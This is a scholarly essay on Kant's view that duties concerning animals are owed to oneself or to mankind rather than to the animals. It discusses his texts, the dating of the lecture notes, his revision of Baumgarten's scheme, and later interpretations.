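# Kant's indirect duties regarding animals

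## Kant's texts and the terms they use

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who taught philosophy at Königsberg in Prussia, held that human beings have duties about how they treat animals but do not owe these duties to the animals. He gave his students the example of a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him. In Kant's view, the man does not wrong the dog, since a dog cannot judge, but he still acts wrongly because he damages the kindly qualities in himself that his duties to mankind require him to exercise. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) reprints the passage in Peter Heath's translation.

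The verdict depends on distinguishing what a duty is about from whom it is owed to. A neighbour who promises to water a friend's plants has a duty about the plants, but owes it to the friend. If the plants die of neglect, only the friend has a complaint. A *duty to* a being, or direct duty, is one the agent owes to that being, so breaking it wrongs that being. A *duty with regard to* a being, or indirect duty, concerns the treatment of that being, but the agent owes it to someone else, often himself. Kant uses the German *gegen* for the first relation and *in Ansehung* for the second.

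### Persons, things and humanity

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which Kant seeks the supreme principle of morality. A duty, in Kant's sense, is something a rational being must do or avoid regardless of what it wants. Advice on how to get rich, by contrast, applies only to people who want to get rich.

At 4:428 Kant divides natural beings into two kinds. (The numbers give the volume and page in the Academy edition, the standard German collected works, and many translations print them in the margin.) Beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, and he calls them *things*. He calls rational beings *persons* because their nature marks them out as ends in themselves. "Thing" is a technical term that covers dogs as well as stones, and using it does not commit Kant to the view that dogs feel nothing. In 1797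 he describes animals as having sensation and choice, and Baranzke, in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004), takes this as evidence that he rejected the Cartesian view that animals are machines.

Kant argues that the objects people pursue have worth only because somebody wants or needs them. If all worth were conditional in this way, no practical principle could bind everyone. So if such a principle exists, something must have worth that does not depend on anyone's wanting it. Kant proposes that this is rational nature, which gives persons their special rank. He holds that each human being regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. He presents the claim about other rational beings as a postulate and promises to justify it in the book's final section.

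He draws from this the formula, at 4:429, that we must use humanity, in our own person as in anyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means." The word "merely" means that the formula permits ordinary dealings. A customer who uses a baker as a means to get bread does the baker no wrong.

Kant uses "humanity" to mean rational nature in a person, above all the capacity to set ends and choose means to them, rather than the human species. A rational inhabitant of another planet, a possibility Kant occasionally speculated about, would have humanity in this sense. But the English word can also mean mankind or humaneness, and all these senses appear in translations of the passages on animals. Heath has the man with the dog damage "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", while Louis Infield's translation of Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* (1930) has him damage "that humanity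 which it is his duty to show towards mankind". A reader who knows the *Groundwork* could easily take Infield's sentence to mean that the man violates his own rational nature, but Heath's wording makes it fairly clear that the passage is about a kindly disposition.

Kant also divides duties in two ways, by the person to whom the agent owes them and by their strictness. A *perfect* duty permits no exception for the sake of inclination. An *imperfect* duty tells the agent to promote some end and leaves him latitude about how and how far. The *Groundwork* has one example for each combination:

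| | To oneself | To others |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Not killing oneself to escape misery | Not making a promise one means to break |
| Imperfect | Developing one's talents | Helping people in hardship |

Perfect duties forbid treating humanity merely as a means, and imperfect duties require doing something to further it. Kant eventually classes the duty not to be cruel to animals as a perfect duty to oneself. He knew this category was unusual. The academic usage of his day reserved "perfect" for duties that other people can enforce, and he says in a footnote at 4:421 that he departs from it by also admitting inner perfect duties.

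### What Kant published

Kant's only extended published treatment of animals is in sections 16 to 18 of the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:442–444), the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which covers duties that no court can enforce. In section 16 Kant argues that a human being can have duties only to human beings, since only a person whom we meet in experience can put us under obligation. He holds that anyone who believes otherwise has mistaken a duty to himself with regard to some being for a duty to that being, and he calls this mistake an *amphiboly of moral concepts*. Section 17 applies this diagnosis to minerals and plants and then to animals, where Kant's stated reason against cruelty is that it dulls the agent's sympathy. Section 18 applies it to God. As Baranzke points out, section 17 is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised, so where it and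 the lectures disagree, section 17 is more likely to be his considered view.

Kant's *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, in the opening part of the same work, includes a table of the possible legal relations between human beings and other beings, arranged by who can have rights and who can have duties. For beings that can have neither, Kant writes *vacat* (the place is empty), because such beings are irrational and cannot bind us.

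Kant also remarks briefly on animals in three other published works. In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), at 8:114, he imagines that the first man to take a sheep's fleece for his own use realised, as he did so, that he ranked above the animals and need no longer see them as fellow creatures. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), at 5:76, he says that animals can arouse love or fear in us, but only persons can arouse respect. In the *Anthropology* (1798), at 7:127, he ties personhood to self-consciousness, the ability to think "I", and adds that people may do as they please with things such as irrational animals. Read by itself, that last remark would permit the cruelty that section 17 had condemned a year earlier. It is probably best read as a point about what animals can claim from us, leaving aside our duties to human beings, including ourselves.

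### The lecture notes

The example of the shot dog comes from Kant's lectures on ethics (27:458–460) and appears in none of these works. No manuscript of the lectures in Kant's own hand survives, only students' notebooks, many of them copied from other notebooks.

The set of notes that Heath translated carries the name of Georg Ludwig Collins and, on its title page, the winter semester of 1784–85, when the *Groundwork* was going to press. The lectures it records are almost certainly earlier. Kant in the Classroom's *Moral Philosophy Notes*, an online catalogue of the manuscripts, gives the evidence. In 1926 Wilhelm Krauß compared fifteen sets of notes and showed that twelve, including Collins, agree so closely that they must descend from one lost original. A thirteenth, under the name of Johann Friedrich Kaehler, belongs to the same family. The lectures cannot predate late 1774, because the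 notes mention Basedow's Philanthropinum, a school that opened then, and they cannot be much later, because Kaehler's copy is dated September 1777. The catalogue dates the family to between 1774 and 1777 and gives the winter of 1774–75 as a likely date. Collins, who enrolled in September 1784, most likely bought a ready-made copy and added his own remarks during the course.

A second reason to reject the date on the title page comes from the notes that another student, Christoph Coelestin Mrongovius, took that same winter of 1784–85. Denis and Sensen observe in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics* that these notes are close in content to the *Groundwork*, while the Collins notes differ from it in important ways. But Mrongovius's notes cover only the beginning of the course, so they don't include the discussion of animals, which came near the end.

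So the thirteen copies count as a single source, and their agreement about the dog adds no credibility. The standard English translations are also not based on the best copies. Infield worked from an edition based on Theodor Friedrich Brauer's notebook, and his volume dates the lectures to 1775–1781, a range that later research has narrowed. Krauß ranked both Brauer and Collins among the least reliable copies. The Brauer copyist miswrote the name of the painter Hogarth, whose engravings of cruelty Kant cites in the passage on animals, as "Argasti". Kant in the Classroom judges Kaehler's copy the closest to the lost original, but neither translator used it. It is also not certain how carefully Kant prepared what the students took down. One of them remembered him speaking quite freely from brief notes, and Denis and Sensen report that scholars still disagree over whether he had a written text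 in front of him.

Despite these problems, the passage is still usable. The copies agree on its substance, and its main claim, that we have no direct duties to animals, is the one Kant printed in 1797. But its exact wording is less reliable. Within a few lines of denying direct duties to animals, Kant says in the notes that we do "have duties to animals" because we promote the cause of humanity by fulfilling them. In 1797 he would have called this an amphiboly. The loose wording may come from the student, the copyist or Kant's own lecture, and there is no way to tell which.

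### Baumgarten's order of duties and Kant's revision

The lectures also take the form of a commentary on two textbooks by Alexander Gottlieb Baumgarten (1714–1762), a philosopher in the school of Christian Wolff, because the Prussian authorities required professors to teach from a textbook. Bacin, in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics and Baumgarten's Moral Philosophy* (2015), warns that many of Kant's remarks are replies to Baumgarten even where the notes give no sign of it. In the passage on animals, the notes do show this. Kant first reports that Baumgarten speaks of duties towards beings beneath us and above us, then corrects him by saying that we have no direct duties towards animals.

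Kant was correcting a scheme that put duties to God first, then duties to oneself, then duties to others, with animals and spirits at the end. Baranzke counts animals and spirits as a fourth class. In the table of contents that *Kant in the Classroom* gives for Baumgarten's *Ethica philosophica*, however, they come at the end of the third class, duties toward others. Non-human beings get nine sections there, compared with 139 sections on duties to God. This placement means that Baumgarten counted animals among the others to whom a person owes something.

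| Being concerned | Baumgarten's *Ethica philosophica* | Kant in 1797 |
|---|---|---|
| God | Duties to God, sections 11–149 | Duty to oneself with regard to God, section 18 |
| Oneself | Duties to oneself, sections 150–300 | Duties to oneself, now first in order |
| Other people | Duties to others, sections 301–390 | Duties to others |
| Animals | Duties to others, within sections 391–399 | Duty to oneself with regard to animals, section 17 |
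| Spirits | Duties to others, within sections 391–399 | No separate duty |

Kant took about twenty years to move from the scheme in the middle column to the one in the right-hand column, starting with a change in his view of duties to God. According to Bacin, Baumgarten put these duties first because he thought the moral law ultimately rests on God's will, so that duties to God hold all the others together. Kant thought instead that the moral laws have no author, just as God did not decide that a triangle should have three corners. In the lectures of the 1770s he still follows the textbook's order, but he remarks that religion ought to come at the close of ethics. By the *Groundwork* only duties to oneself and duties to others remain. Duties regarding God and animals return in 1797, in the section on the amphiboly, which Kant labels an episode. The contents list of *The Metaphysic of Ethics*,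 an old English translation of the 1797 work, places this section at the end of the strict duties to oneself, after the chapters on suicide, lying, avarice, false humility and conscience. Spirits, which had a single paragraph in the lectures advising people to keep away from them, are gone except for a passing mention of angels.

Kant reclassified duties regarding animals as duties to oneself rather than to others. He did the same with lying and flattery, which the tradition had treated mainly as offences against other people. This suggests that he was not just disposing of an awkward case. Bacin shows that Kant came to think lying and flattery affect the agent's esteem for his own person more directly than they affect anyone else's condition.

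The two main texts differ on whom the duties concerning animals are owed to, and this difference holds despite the problems of dating and copying. In the lectures of the 1770s they are indirect duties to mankind, so the man with the dog fails in something he owes to other people. In section 17 of the 1797 text they are duties to oneself. The person or people to whom an "indirect duty" is owed therefore depend on the text, and the famous dog passage expresses the earlier view.

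## Why Kant holds that only persons can be owed duties

In the lectures of the 1770s, Kant bases his denial of duties to animals on what animals are worth. Sargentis, in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, quotes him as saying that animals have no self-consciousness and so exist only as means, while the human being is an end. In section 16 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant instead asks what it takes for one being to put another under an obligation, and concludes that animals cannot do it. He makes no claim there about the worth of animals, and he argues for his claim about worth separately, in the *Groundwork*. The argument from worth and the argument from obligation have different premises and weaknesses, though they are easy to confuse.

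### The argument of section 16

Kant's reasoning takes up a single paragraph (6:442). Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. A duty to some subject is moral constraint by that subject's will.
2. So the subject who constrains must be a person.
3. The agent must also meet this person in experience. The duty requires him to work towards the end of that person's will, and he can do this only if both of them exist.
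4. Experience acquaints us with no being, apart from human beings, that is capable of obligation, whether of binding others or of having duties itself.
5. So a human being has duties only to human beings, himself included.
6. When he thinks he has a duty to some other being, he has mistaken a duty to himself with regard to that being for a duty to it.

Kant's argument rests mainly on the idea of constraint. A man who has borrowed money and would rather keep it is bound by the lender's will. The lender can insist on payment or waive it, and waiving it ends the duty. A dog whining at the door also puts pressure on its owner, and may get him out of his chair, but it appeals to no rule that the owner must accept. Kant grants that animals have choice (*Willkür*), but as Sargentis points out, he repeatedly distinguishes animal choice, which sensory impulses determine, from human choice, which reason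 can determine. So Kant can admit that a dog wants many things and still deny that its wants morally constrain anyone.

This account of constraint has to fit Kant's doctrine of autonomy, which holds that rational agents are subject only to laws they give themselves. Another person therefore cannot bind me just by giving orders. If the lender demands twice what he lent, the borrower has no duty to pay it. The lender's will binds the borrower only where it expresses a law that the borrower's own reason also endorses. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, writes that obligation between persons is symmetrical because each autonomous being both makes the moral law and is subject to it. On this account, only a person can constrain others, because a being without reason has no part in making the law and its will therefore has no authority.

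Duties of love are harder to explain this way. Kant says that helping someone in need is meritorious, while showing him respect is a debt, and Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, notes that for this reason Kant does not describe every duty as "owed" in the strict sense. A beggar cannot demand help from a particular passer-by as a lender can demand repayment. Yet Kant lists beneficence among the duties to others, so the beggar's will must constrain the passer-by in some weaker way. Kant's remark about ends suggests that this constraint may consist in the passer-by having to make some of the beggar's ends his own.

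Critics can object to that weaker reading, because a hungry dog also seems to be pursuing something. Müller holds that a duty's content, the end it prescribes, directs it towards another being, and that its binding force comes entirely from the agent's own autonomy. Nobody else's will has to be involved. Sargentis replies that this does not fit Kant's idea of a kingdom of ends, a systematic union of rational beings under common laws. Sargentis's view is the better reading of section 16, since Kant explicitly makes the other subject's will the source of the constraint. It is much less clear whether Kant needed to do so, because if my own reason already supplies the law, it is not obvious what the other person's will adds.

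### What the two conditions exclude

Kant divides the beings to which people wrongly think they have duties into impersonal and superhuman ones. Minerals, plants and animals are impersonal, so they fail the condition that whoever places us under a duty must be a person. God and angels would be persons, but we do not meet them in experience. In this argument, an animal's ability to suffer has no bearing on whether we owe it anything. Suffering matters in section 17, where Kant explains what we must do about animals and why cruelty is worse than wanton damage to a crystal.

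Kant concludes that we have duties only to persons. His narrower conclusion, that we have duties only to human beings, also depends on the empirical claim that human beings are the only persons we meet. It would change if we came across another rational species or if some animals turned out to be rational. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, recommends that Kantians give up the premise that animals are nonrational. But a person in Kant's sense must be able to recognise a law as binding and act on it against inclination, and an ape does not show this ability by solving puzzles.

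Kant's theory makes it difficult to say what would show that a being is a person. The capacity to act freely sets persons apart, but at 4:455 of the *Groundwork* he says that freedom is not a concept we draw from experience. So "experience" cannot show us directly that anyone is a person. Kant must mean that we meet beings whom we take to be persons because of how they act and speak. He offers no test for this in section 16, and biology doesn't supply one either. Baranzke argues, against critics who appeal to our kinship with other species, that a biological description of a human being gives no reason to regard even him as a moral subject.

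Kant bases the experience condition on what duty requires us to do. To have a duty to someone is in part to further what that person wills, and we cannot do this for a being if we know neither that it exists nor what it wants. De Haro Romo (2019), in *La aclaración kantiana de la anfibología de los conceptos morales*, quotes the German sentence in which Kant says that something that exists only in thought cannot bring about any result in accordance with ends.

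Taken strictly, this condition would rule out more than God. De Haro Romo notes that future generations would be peculiar holders of rights, since they do not exist yet, although some Kant scholars think that duties concerning them are possible. The dead are also a problem, because Kant allows in the *Doctrine of Right* (6:295) that slander can wrong a man after his death. Perhaps the condition requires only that the person belong to a kind we know from experience, which would include dead and unborn people but still exclude God.

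### Religion as the parallel case

In section 18 Kant treats God the same way he treats animals in section 17. He says we have a duty of religion, which is to recognise all our duties *as if* they were divine commands, but this is not a duty to God. Our own reason forms the idea of God, partly to make sense of the purposive order we find in nature and partly to strengthen our motive to act well. The idea does not present us with an actual being who could bind us. Experience or revelation would first have to establish that God exists. Kant concludes that having religion is a duty human beings owe to themselves.

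Kant returns to the point at the end of the book (6:487), in a passage that de Haro Romo quotes. He says we cannot easily picture obligation without thinking of someone else whose will imposes it, and so we think of God. He calls the ground for this merely "subjective-logical". It is a fact about how human beings picture obligation and gives no evidence that another will is actually at work. Kant leaves room for duties of worship within a revealed religion but places them outside philosophical ethics.

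Kant holds that we have no duties to God either, though God ranks above every human being, so low regard for a being is not his reason for denying that we have duties to it. The duties regarding animals and God protect or strengthen something in the agent, namely sympathy in the case of animals and the moral motive itself in the case of God.

Kant's table of legal relations in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:241) combines the questions of reason and experience, and only one of its four places is filled.

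| What the other being has | Who this would be | Is there such a relation? | Kant's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rights nor duties | Beings without reason | No | They cannot bind us |
| Both rights and duties | Human beings | Yes | It is the relation of human beings to one another |
| Duties only | Slaves or serfs | No | They would be human beings without personality |
| Rights only | God | No, as far as philosophy can tell | God is not an object of possible experience |

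For Kant, animals have no rights because they lack reason and so cannot bind us. Their inability to have duties is a second consequence of that lack, not the reason they have no rights, as people often suppose. Kant's entry for God shows that he accepts one-way obligation. God would have no duties either, but Kant does not count that against God's having rights. His only complaint is that we do not meet God in experience.

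Among human beings, the ability to have duties and the ability to put others under obligation always go together, because both come with practical reason. This is presumably why Kant treats the category of slaves, beings with duties but no rights, as empty. In *The Science of Right*, he similarly defines innate equality as a person's independence from being bound by others to more than he can bind them to in return.

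### The amphiboly

Kant must still explain why so many people believe they have duties to their animals. In older logic, an *amphiboly* was an expression with two possible readings, and de Haro Romo traces the term back to Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*. Kant gives it a more specific sense in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), his book on the limits of human knowledge, where he accuses Leibniz of committing one.

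Leibniz held that if two things share all their properties, they are one thing. Kant agrees that two concepts with exactly the same content are one concept. But two drops of water can match in every quality and still be two drops, because they are in different places, and we know about places through the senses. In Kant's view, Leibniz treated objects of the senses as if they were objects of thought alone. To avoid this mistake, we have to ask where our representations come from before we compare them. Kant calls this *transcendental reflection*, which he defines at A260/B316 as consciousness of how given representations relate to our different sources of knowledge.

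In 1797 Kant asks the same kind of question about duties. Suppose a man feels bound to treat his old horse well. Because the duty is about the horse, he assumes he owes it to the horse. Sargentis and Camenzind both describe this as confusing the object of a duty with its source. Müller describes it as a mistake about the duty's form, not its content, because the man is right about how he should treat the horse and wrong only about whom he owes that treatment to.

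De Haro Romo stresses that Kant corrects both errors by moving something to its proper place. Leibniz's principle remains true of concepts, and the duty about the horse remains a duty. This is a fair description, but the diagnosis assumes that there is a duty to treat horses well. Kant cannot derive that duty from the fact that people misdescribe it, so he needs a separate reason for thinking that it exists, which he gives in section 17.

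Kant also needs a reason for saying that the duty is owed to oneself. The argument in section 16 shows at most that it isn't owed to the horse. It could still be owed to other people, as Kant taught in the 1770s. Sargentis observes that section 16 seems at first to leave this possibility open, but that every case Kant goes on to discuss is a duty to oneself. Kant's reason must come from what these duties require, which is that the agent look after his own moral dispositions.

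Scholars disagree about how closely the moral error resembles the one in the first *Critique*. Alexander Broadie and Elizabeth Pybus argued in 1974 that they are the same error, in which someone confuses an object of pure understanding with an appearance. Müller objects that Kant calls the error in the *Critique* a *transcendental* amphiboly but does not call the moral one transcendental. He treats them as two species of a wider kind. Müller seems right, because a horse and its owner are both objects of experience, and nobody who feels grateful to a horse has mistaken it for an object of pure thought. De Haro Romo also finds the word "amphiboly" in the lectures (27:337), where it describes people who take worship to be a direct service to God when it is a means to moral religion. If the word goes back to the lost original of the 1770s, Kant was using it for a confusion about duties several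 years before he published his criticism of Leibniz.

Müller and Sargentis add that the confusion persists even after we recognize it, and Sargentis compares it to an optical illusion. This is psychologically plausible, since someone who accepts Kant's theory will probably still feel that he owes his dog something. But Kant does not say this in section 16, and Müller offers it only as a presumption. In the first *Critique*, the error that Kant says persists after it is exposed is *transcendental illusion* (A297/B353), which leads people to make metaphysical claims about the soul, the world and God. He seems to think that careful reflection can clear up an amphiboly.

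### The argument about worth in the *Groundwork*

At 4:427–429, Kant looks for something with unconditional worth and rejects three candidates before settling on rational nature.

- The things people want have worth only on the condition that somebody wants them.
- Inclinations themselves do not have absolute worth either. Kant thinks that every rational being would wish to be entirely free of them.
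- Natural beings without reason have only relative worth, as means.

Kant gives reasons for the first two rejections, but he merely states the third. Camenzind suggests that Kant mentions animals here because they act from inclination alone, and a being that consists only of inclinations cannot have a worth that inclinations lack. Even if this is what Kant had in mind, the inference is weak. An animal has inclinations, but it isn't identical with them. A person might wish to be rid of his hunger without wishing to be rid of himself, and the same distinction applies to a dog and its hunger.

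The phrase "relative worth" also leaves open to whom the worth is relative. Water is good for a thirsty dog whether or not any human has a use for the dog. Camenzind makes a similar point using the American philosopher Tom Regan's account of animals as subjects whose lives go well or badly for them, independently of their usefulness to others. De Haro Romo objects that when we speak of what is good from an animal's own point of view, we show only how inclined we are to describe animals as if they were human. But in a note in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (5:464), which Sargentis quotes, Kant says that we may correctly infer by analogy that animals act according to representations and are not machines. If a dog represents the water and feels its thirst, we are not projecting human traits onto the dog when we say that drinking is good for it.

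The argument by elimination has another limit. Even if Kant has shown that rational nature has absolute worth, it does not follow that nothing else has it unless his reasons for rejecting every other candidate are good, and he has given none for rejecting animals. Camenzind reports that Kantians widely agree that Kant presupposes his theory of value more than he argues for it.

Kant also cannot rely on the idea that nature made animals for our use. He comes close to it in *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, where the first man tells the sheep that nature gave it its fleece for him. Camenzind objects that evolution did not produce sheep for the sake of people. A Kantian can answer that the claim was about how we are entitled to regard sheep, not about how they came to have wool. Evolution does not refute the claim on that reading, but the entitlement still needs an argument.

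Kant offers a better argument a few pages later, at 4:436, where he says that nothing has any worth except the worth that the law determines for it, and that lawgiving itself must therefore have a dignity beyond comparison. This explains why the beings who make the moral law have a special rank, but it does not settle what worth they must assign to everything else. Nothing Kant says here prevents rational lawgivers from deciding that an animal's good counts for its own sake, and Korsgaard argues in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that they must regard animals as ends in themselves.

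### From making no claims to being a mere means

The *Groundwork* argument is weak where it concerns animals, and a defender of Kant might hope that section 16 could make up for this. Camenzind argues that even if an animal cannot put us under obligation, it does not follow that we may treat it as a mere means, and compares animals with the group that Kant calls *passive citizens*.

In the *Doctrine of Right* (6:314), Kant gives the vote only to people he considers economically and socially independent. Women, children, apprentices and domestic servants are passive citizens, who take no part in making the laws, but the laws still protect them. Camenzind says we can infer that active citizens stand in a special relation to each other because they legislate together, but not that everyone else has merely instrumental value or that the legislators may use them as they like. Similarly, the fact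 that rational beings bind one another concerns relations among rational beings and leaves our relation to animals undecided.

Camenzind thinks that Kantians miss this because autonomy has several roles in Kant's theory. It is the foundation of morality, it gives rational beings their dignity, and it qualifies them for equal membership in the kingdom of ends. An animal's lack of autonomy certainly disqualifies it from membership. But Kant would need two further arguments, one to show that everything without autonomy has only instrumental value and another to show that autonomous beings have a right to treat it accordingly.

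A Kantian can fairly object to the comparison because passive citizens are persons. Kant holds that the innate right to freedom belongs to every human being "in virtue of his humanity", and that the dependence of passive citizens does not conflict with their freedom and equality as human beings (6:315). A servant has no vote, but his master can still wrong him. Children are persons too, and Kant argues that parents owe them care because they brought them into the world without their consent (6:280). Camenzind claims that, on Kant's concept of duty, active citizens would have no obligations to women, children and servants. Here Camenzind mistakes passive citizens' lack of civil standing for a lack of moral standing. So they are not an example of beings who cannot obligate us but whom we must still treat as more than means.

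Camenzind's logical point holds without the example, and Kant's treatment of God supports it better. According to section 18, we cannot have duties to God, yet Kant does not conclude that God is a mere means. So a being's worth does not follow merely from whether we can owe it duties. The Kantian will answer that God is a person and animals are not. That is true, but then the conclusion about animals rests on their not being persons, and Kant gives no argument in the *Groundwork* for the link between not being a person and having only relative worth.

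The best Kantian answer is probably to give up the inference and say that Kant never needed it. An act is permissible if no duty forbids it. If every duty is owed to some person, and animals are not persons, then only our duties to persons limit what we may do to animals. Kantians don't have to prove that animals exist for our sake or that we hold a special right over them. De Haro Romo similarly follows the Kant scholar Oliver Sensen in placing the burden of proof on those who claim rights for animals, and he allows that animals may have a high value even though they lack dignity.

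This answer abandons Kant's claim that beings without reason have worth only as means. It also makes the whole argument depend on the assumption that every duty is owed to someone. Kant uses that assumption to infer that a duty not owed to the animal must be owed to oneself, but he does not defend it in section 16, and Allen Wood, a leading interpreter of Kant, rejects it. Without it, a Kantian could accept that a dog cannot place anyone under a duty and still hold that hurting the dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog.

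## What a duty with regard to a being is and how strictly it binds

A duty with regard to a being involves three roles: the person who has the duty, the person to whom he owes it, and whatever the duty concerns. One individual can fill two of these roles. If a man promises to drive his brother to the station, he owes this to his brother, and the duty also concerns his brother. Kant denies that we owe animals anything, so on his view we owe any duty with regard to an animal to someone other than the animal.

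### A book, a child and a cheque

Broadie and Pybus give the simplest example in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*. Suppose someone lends us a book on the understanding that we will return it undamaged. We then have a duty with regard to the book, not to damage it, but only because we already have a duty to the lender. Broadie and Pybus base their account on Kant's principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means to it.

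A duty "with regard to" something can concern a person as well as an object. *When the Tail Wags the Dog* (Timmermann 2005) gives the example of a parent who leaves a child with a sitter. The sitter's duty concerns the child, but he owes it to the parent. The child benefits from his care, but if he goes home early, he breaks his word to the parent. So the person to whom we owe a duty need not be the one who benefits from it.

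Timmermann admits the comparison with animals is imperfect. The sitter takes on his duty voluntarily, whereas everyone presumably has duties regarding animals without having agreed to them. A child also has the potential to become a full moral agent, so we owe some things to the child directly. A sitter who slaps the child wrongs the child as well as the parent, but Kant thinks a groom who beats a horse does not wrong the horse.

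Timmermann's other example is a man who owes a debt. If he can repay it only by cheque, he has an indirect duty to write one. If he also has cash on him, his indirect duty is to pay one way or the other. Writing the cheque is good only as a way of settling the debt.

Müller distinguishes two meanings of "indirect duty", which the sitter and the cheque illustrate. Writers on animal ethics, following Tom Regan, usually mean a duty, like the sitter's, that the agent owes to someone other than its main beneficiary. Kant usually means something that happens to be a means of fulfilling a duty but is not itself a duty, like the cheque. Much of the disagreement about how strictly duties regarding animals bind us concerns which example they resemble.

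### Filling the roles for a horse

Suppose a carter is about to whip an exhausted horse. The carter has a duty not to whip it, and that duty concerns the horse. According to Kant in 1797, the carter owes this duty to himself, not to the horse.

A duty to oneself looks odd, because a person who is owed something can waive it, as a lender can waive a debt. If the carter owes the duty only to himself, it seems that he could release himself whenever he liked, and so would not be bound at all. Kant raises this puzzle at 6:417 and answers that a human being can think of himself in two ways. He is under the duty as a natural being who has reason, and he is the source of the duty as a being with inner freedom, which Kant identifies with the humanity in his person. So the carter cannot excuse himself by deciding that he doesn't mind becoming callous, because he owes the duty to his own rational nature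 and cannot waive it just because he prefers to.

The distinction between duties *to* a being and duties *with regard to* a being predates Kant. Baranzke traces its spread in the seventeenth century to the works of Samuel Pufendorf and Christian Thomasius, two founders of modern natural law. By Kant's time it appeared in standard German reference works, for example in the article on animals in Zedler's encyclopaedia. Thomasius held that we have duties with regard to animals and that we owe those duties to God. Kant kept the form of this view but changed, more than once, the person to whom we owe the duty.

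| Duty | Who has it | To whom he owes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a book undamaged | The borrower | The lender | The book |
| Looking after a child | The sitter | The parent | The child |
| Paying a debt by cheque | The debtor | The creditor | The cheque |
| Not tormenting a horse (Thomasius) | The carter | God | The horse |
| Not tormenting a horse (Kant's lectures of the 1770s) | The carter | Mankind | The horse |
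| Not tormenting a horse (Kant in 1797) | The carter | Himself | The horse |

### From mankind to oneself

In the lectures of the 1770s, Kant describes duties regarding animals as "indirect duties to humanity" (27:459). Timmermann suspects a mistake in the notes and thinks Kant probably called them direct duties to oneself, as he did in 1797. But the example of the shot dog also appeals to duties to mankind, and Müller cites another passage in the notes (27:413) where Kant counts duties regarding animals as duties to other people. Müller treats this as a further error by the note-taker. Kant more likely changed his mind, since the passages agree and he later reclassified lying and flattery in the same way.

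Kant seems to have made the change before 1797. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, quotes a remark from Kant's lectures that tormenting animals, or treating them without love, is "demeaning to ourselves." The remark comes from a later course, on which the lawyer Johann Friedrich Vigilantius took notes in 1793–94.

Broadie and Pybus think Kant never properly understood how his two positions are related. They argue that anyone who breaks a duty to another person also fails to do justice to his own rational nature, and so breaks a duty to himself. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person might commit suicide without using anyone else merely as a means. If they are right, Kant could have left other people out of the argument.

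At 6:417 Kant writes that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, because other people can bind me only through a law that my own reason gives me. This is a claim about how any duty comes to bind us. Kant also divides his book into duties to oneself and duties to others, which he would have no reason to do if this claim made every broken promise a breach of duty to oneself in the ordinary sense. The duties to oneself are a definite list, and when he included the duty not to be cruel to animals in it, he was making a more specific claim than that all duties bind us through our own reason.

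Whether a person owes this duty to others or to himself matters when nobody else is around. Suppose a shipwrecked man lives alone on an island with a herd of goats and tortures them for amusement. If he owes it to other people to treat the goats kindly, because callousness will make him hard on people too, it is difficult to say what he has done wrong, since there is no one for him to be hard on. If he owes it to himself, he is breaking the duty now, even if he is never rescued.

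### What follows from the place of section 17

Baranzke bases an interpretation on Kant's placement of section 17 at the end of the perfect duties to oneself. Baranzke argues that Kant would have put it among the duties to others if his aim had been to protect other people, and among the imperfect duties to oneself, which begin immediately after the passage on animals and God, if his aim had been self-improvement. Baranzke concludes that the already traditional argument that cruelty hardens people has little weight in Kant's mature view. Camenzind, who is otherwise critical of Kant, agrees that Kant's highest class of duties protects animals and that Kant forbids torturing them even when it harms no third party.

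The placement of the duty is good evidence of whom Kant thinks we owe it to and how strict he takes it to be, but weaker evidence of his reason for it. The only reason he gives against cruelty in section 17 is that it dulls sympathy, a disposition he values because it is useful in our dealings with other people. Baranzke has to treat this argument as a minor one and infer the main argument from where the duty appears in the book.

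The difficulty is clearer when we compare cruelty with lying, which also violates a perfect duty to oneself. Timmermann uses this comparison to explain the structure of the duty. A man needs someone else to be truthful to, but in most cases a lie does not violate that person's rights, and truthfulness is primarily a duty to oneself. However, Kant thinks that a liar throws away his dignity in the act of lying, whatever happens afterwards (6:429), and he makes no such claim about whipping a horse. In section 17 he objects to what whipping does to the man's feelings, so he supports the two duties in different ways even though they belong to the same class.

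Kant's placement of section 17 among the perfect duties can be reconciled with the reason he gives for the duty. At 6:419 he says that the negative duties to oneself concern moral self-preservation, while the positive ones concern making oneself more perfect. Sympathy is a natural predisposition that helps people act morally. Destroying it goes against moral self-preservation, so a ban on destroying it belongs among the perfect duties, whereas a duty to strengthen it would belong with the duties of self-improvement. This reading keeps the causal argument, which Baranzke plays down.

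Müller also has a fairly good answer about the castaway. He holds that we must keep ourselves in good moral condition whether or not we will ever need sympathy to treat someone well. Just as a lifeboat crew has to maintain its boat in calm weather, the castaway has to keep his sympathy because a ship may come. The answer is less convincing if he knows that no ship will come, because he would then have to preserve a disposition that can never do what Kant values it for. Kant probably thought that the castaway must do so anyway, since he owes the duty to himself, but section 17 contains no argument for this.

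### Whether an indirect duty is really a duty

Broadie and Pybus deny that Kant's indirect duties regarding animals are duties in his own sense. Kant derives duty from rationality as such, so they think a duty cannot depend on a fact about human psychology. If cruelty makes human beings callous, we learn this from experience, and it might be false of other rational beings. In their view, a rule against cruelty based on this effect is a rule for protecting our psychological health and lacks the moral authority of a duty.

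But Kant accepts that some duties depend on human nature. Schoenecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung*, quotes the opening of section 34 (6:456), where Kant says that using our shared joy and sorrow to promote active benevolence is a particular duty, "though only a conditional one." Kant explains that the human being counts here as an animal endowed with reason as well as a rational being. So we may have a duty to protect our sympathy even though angels would not need to protect theirs. But calling the duty "conditional" concedes part of the objection.

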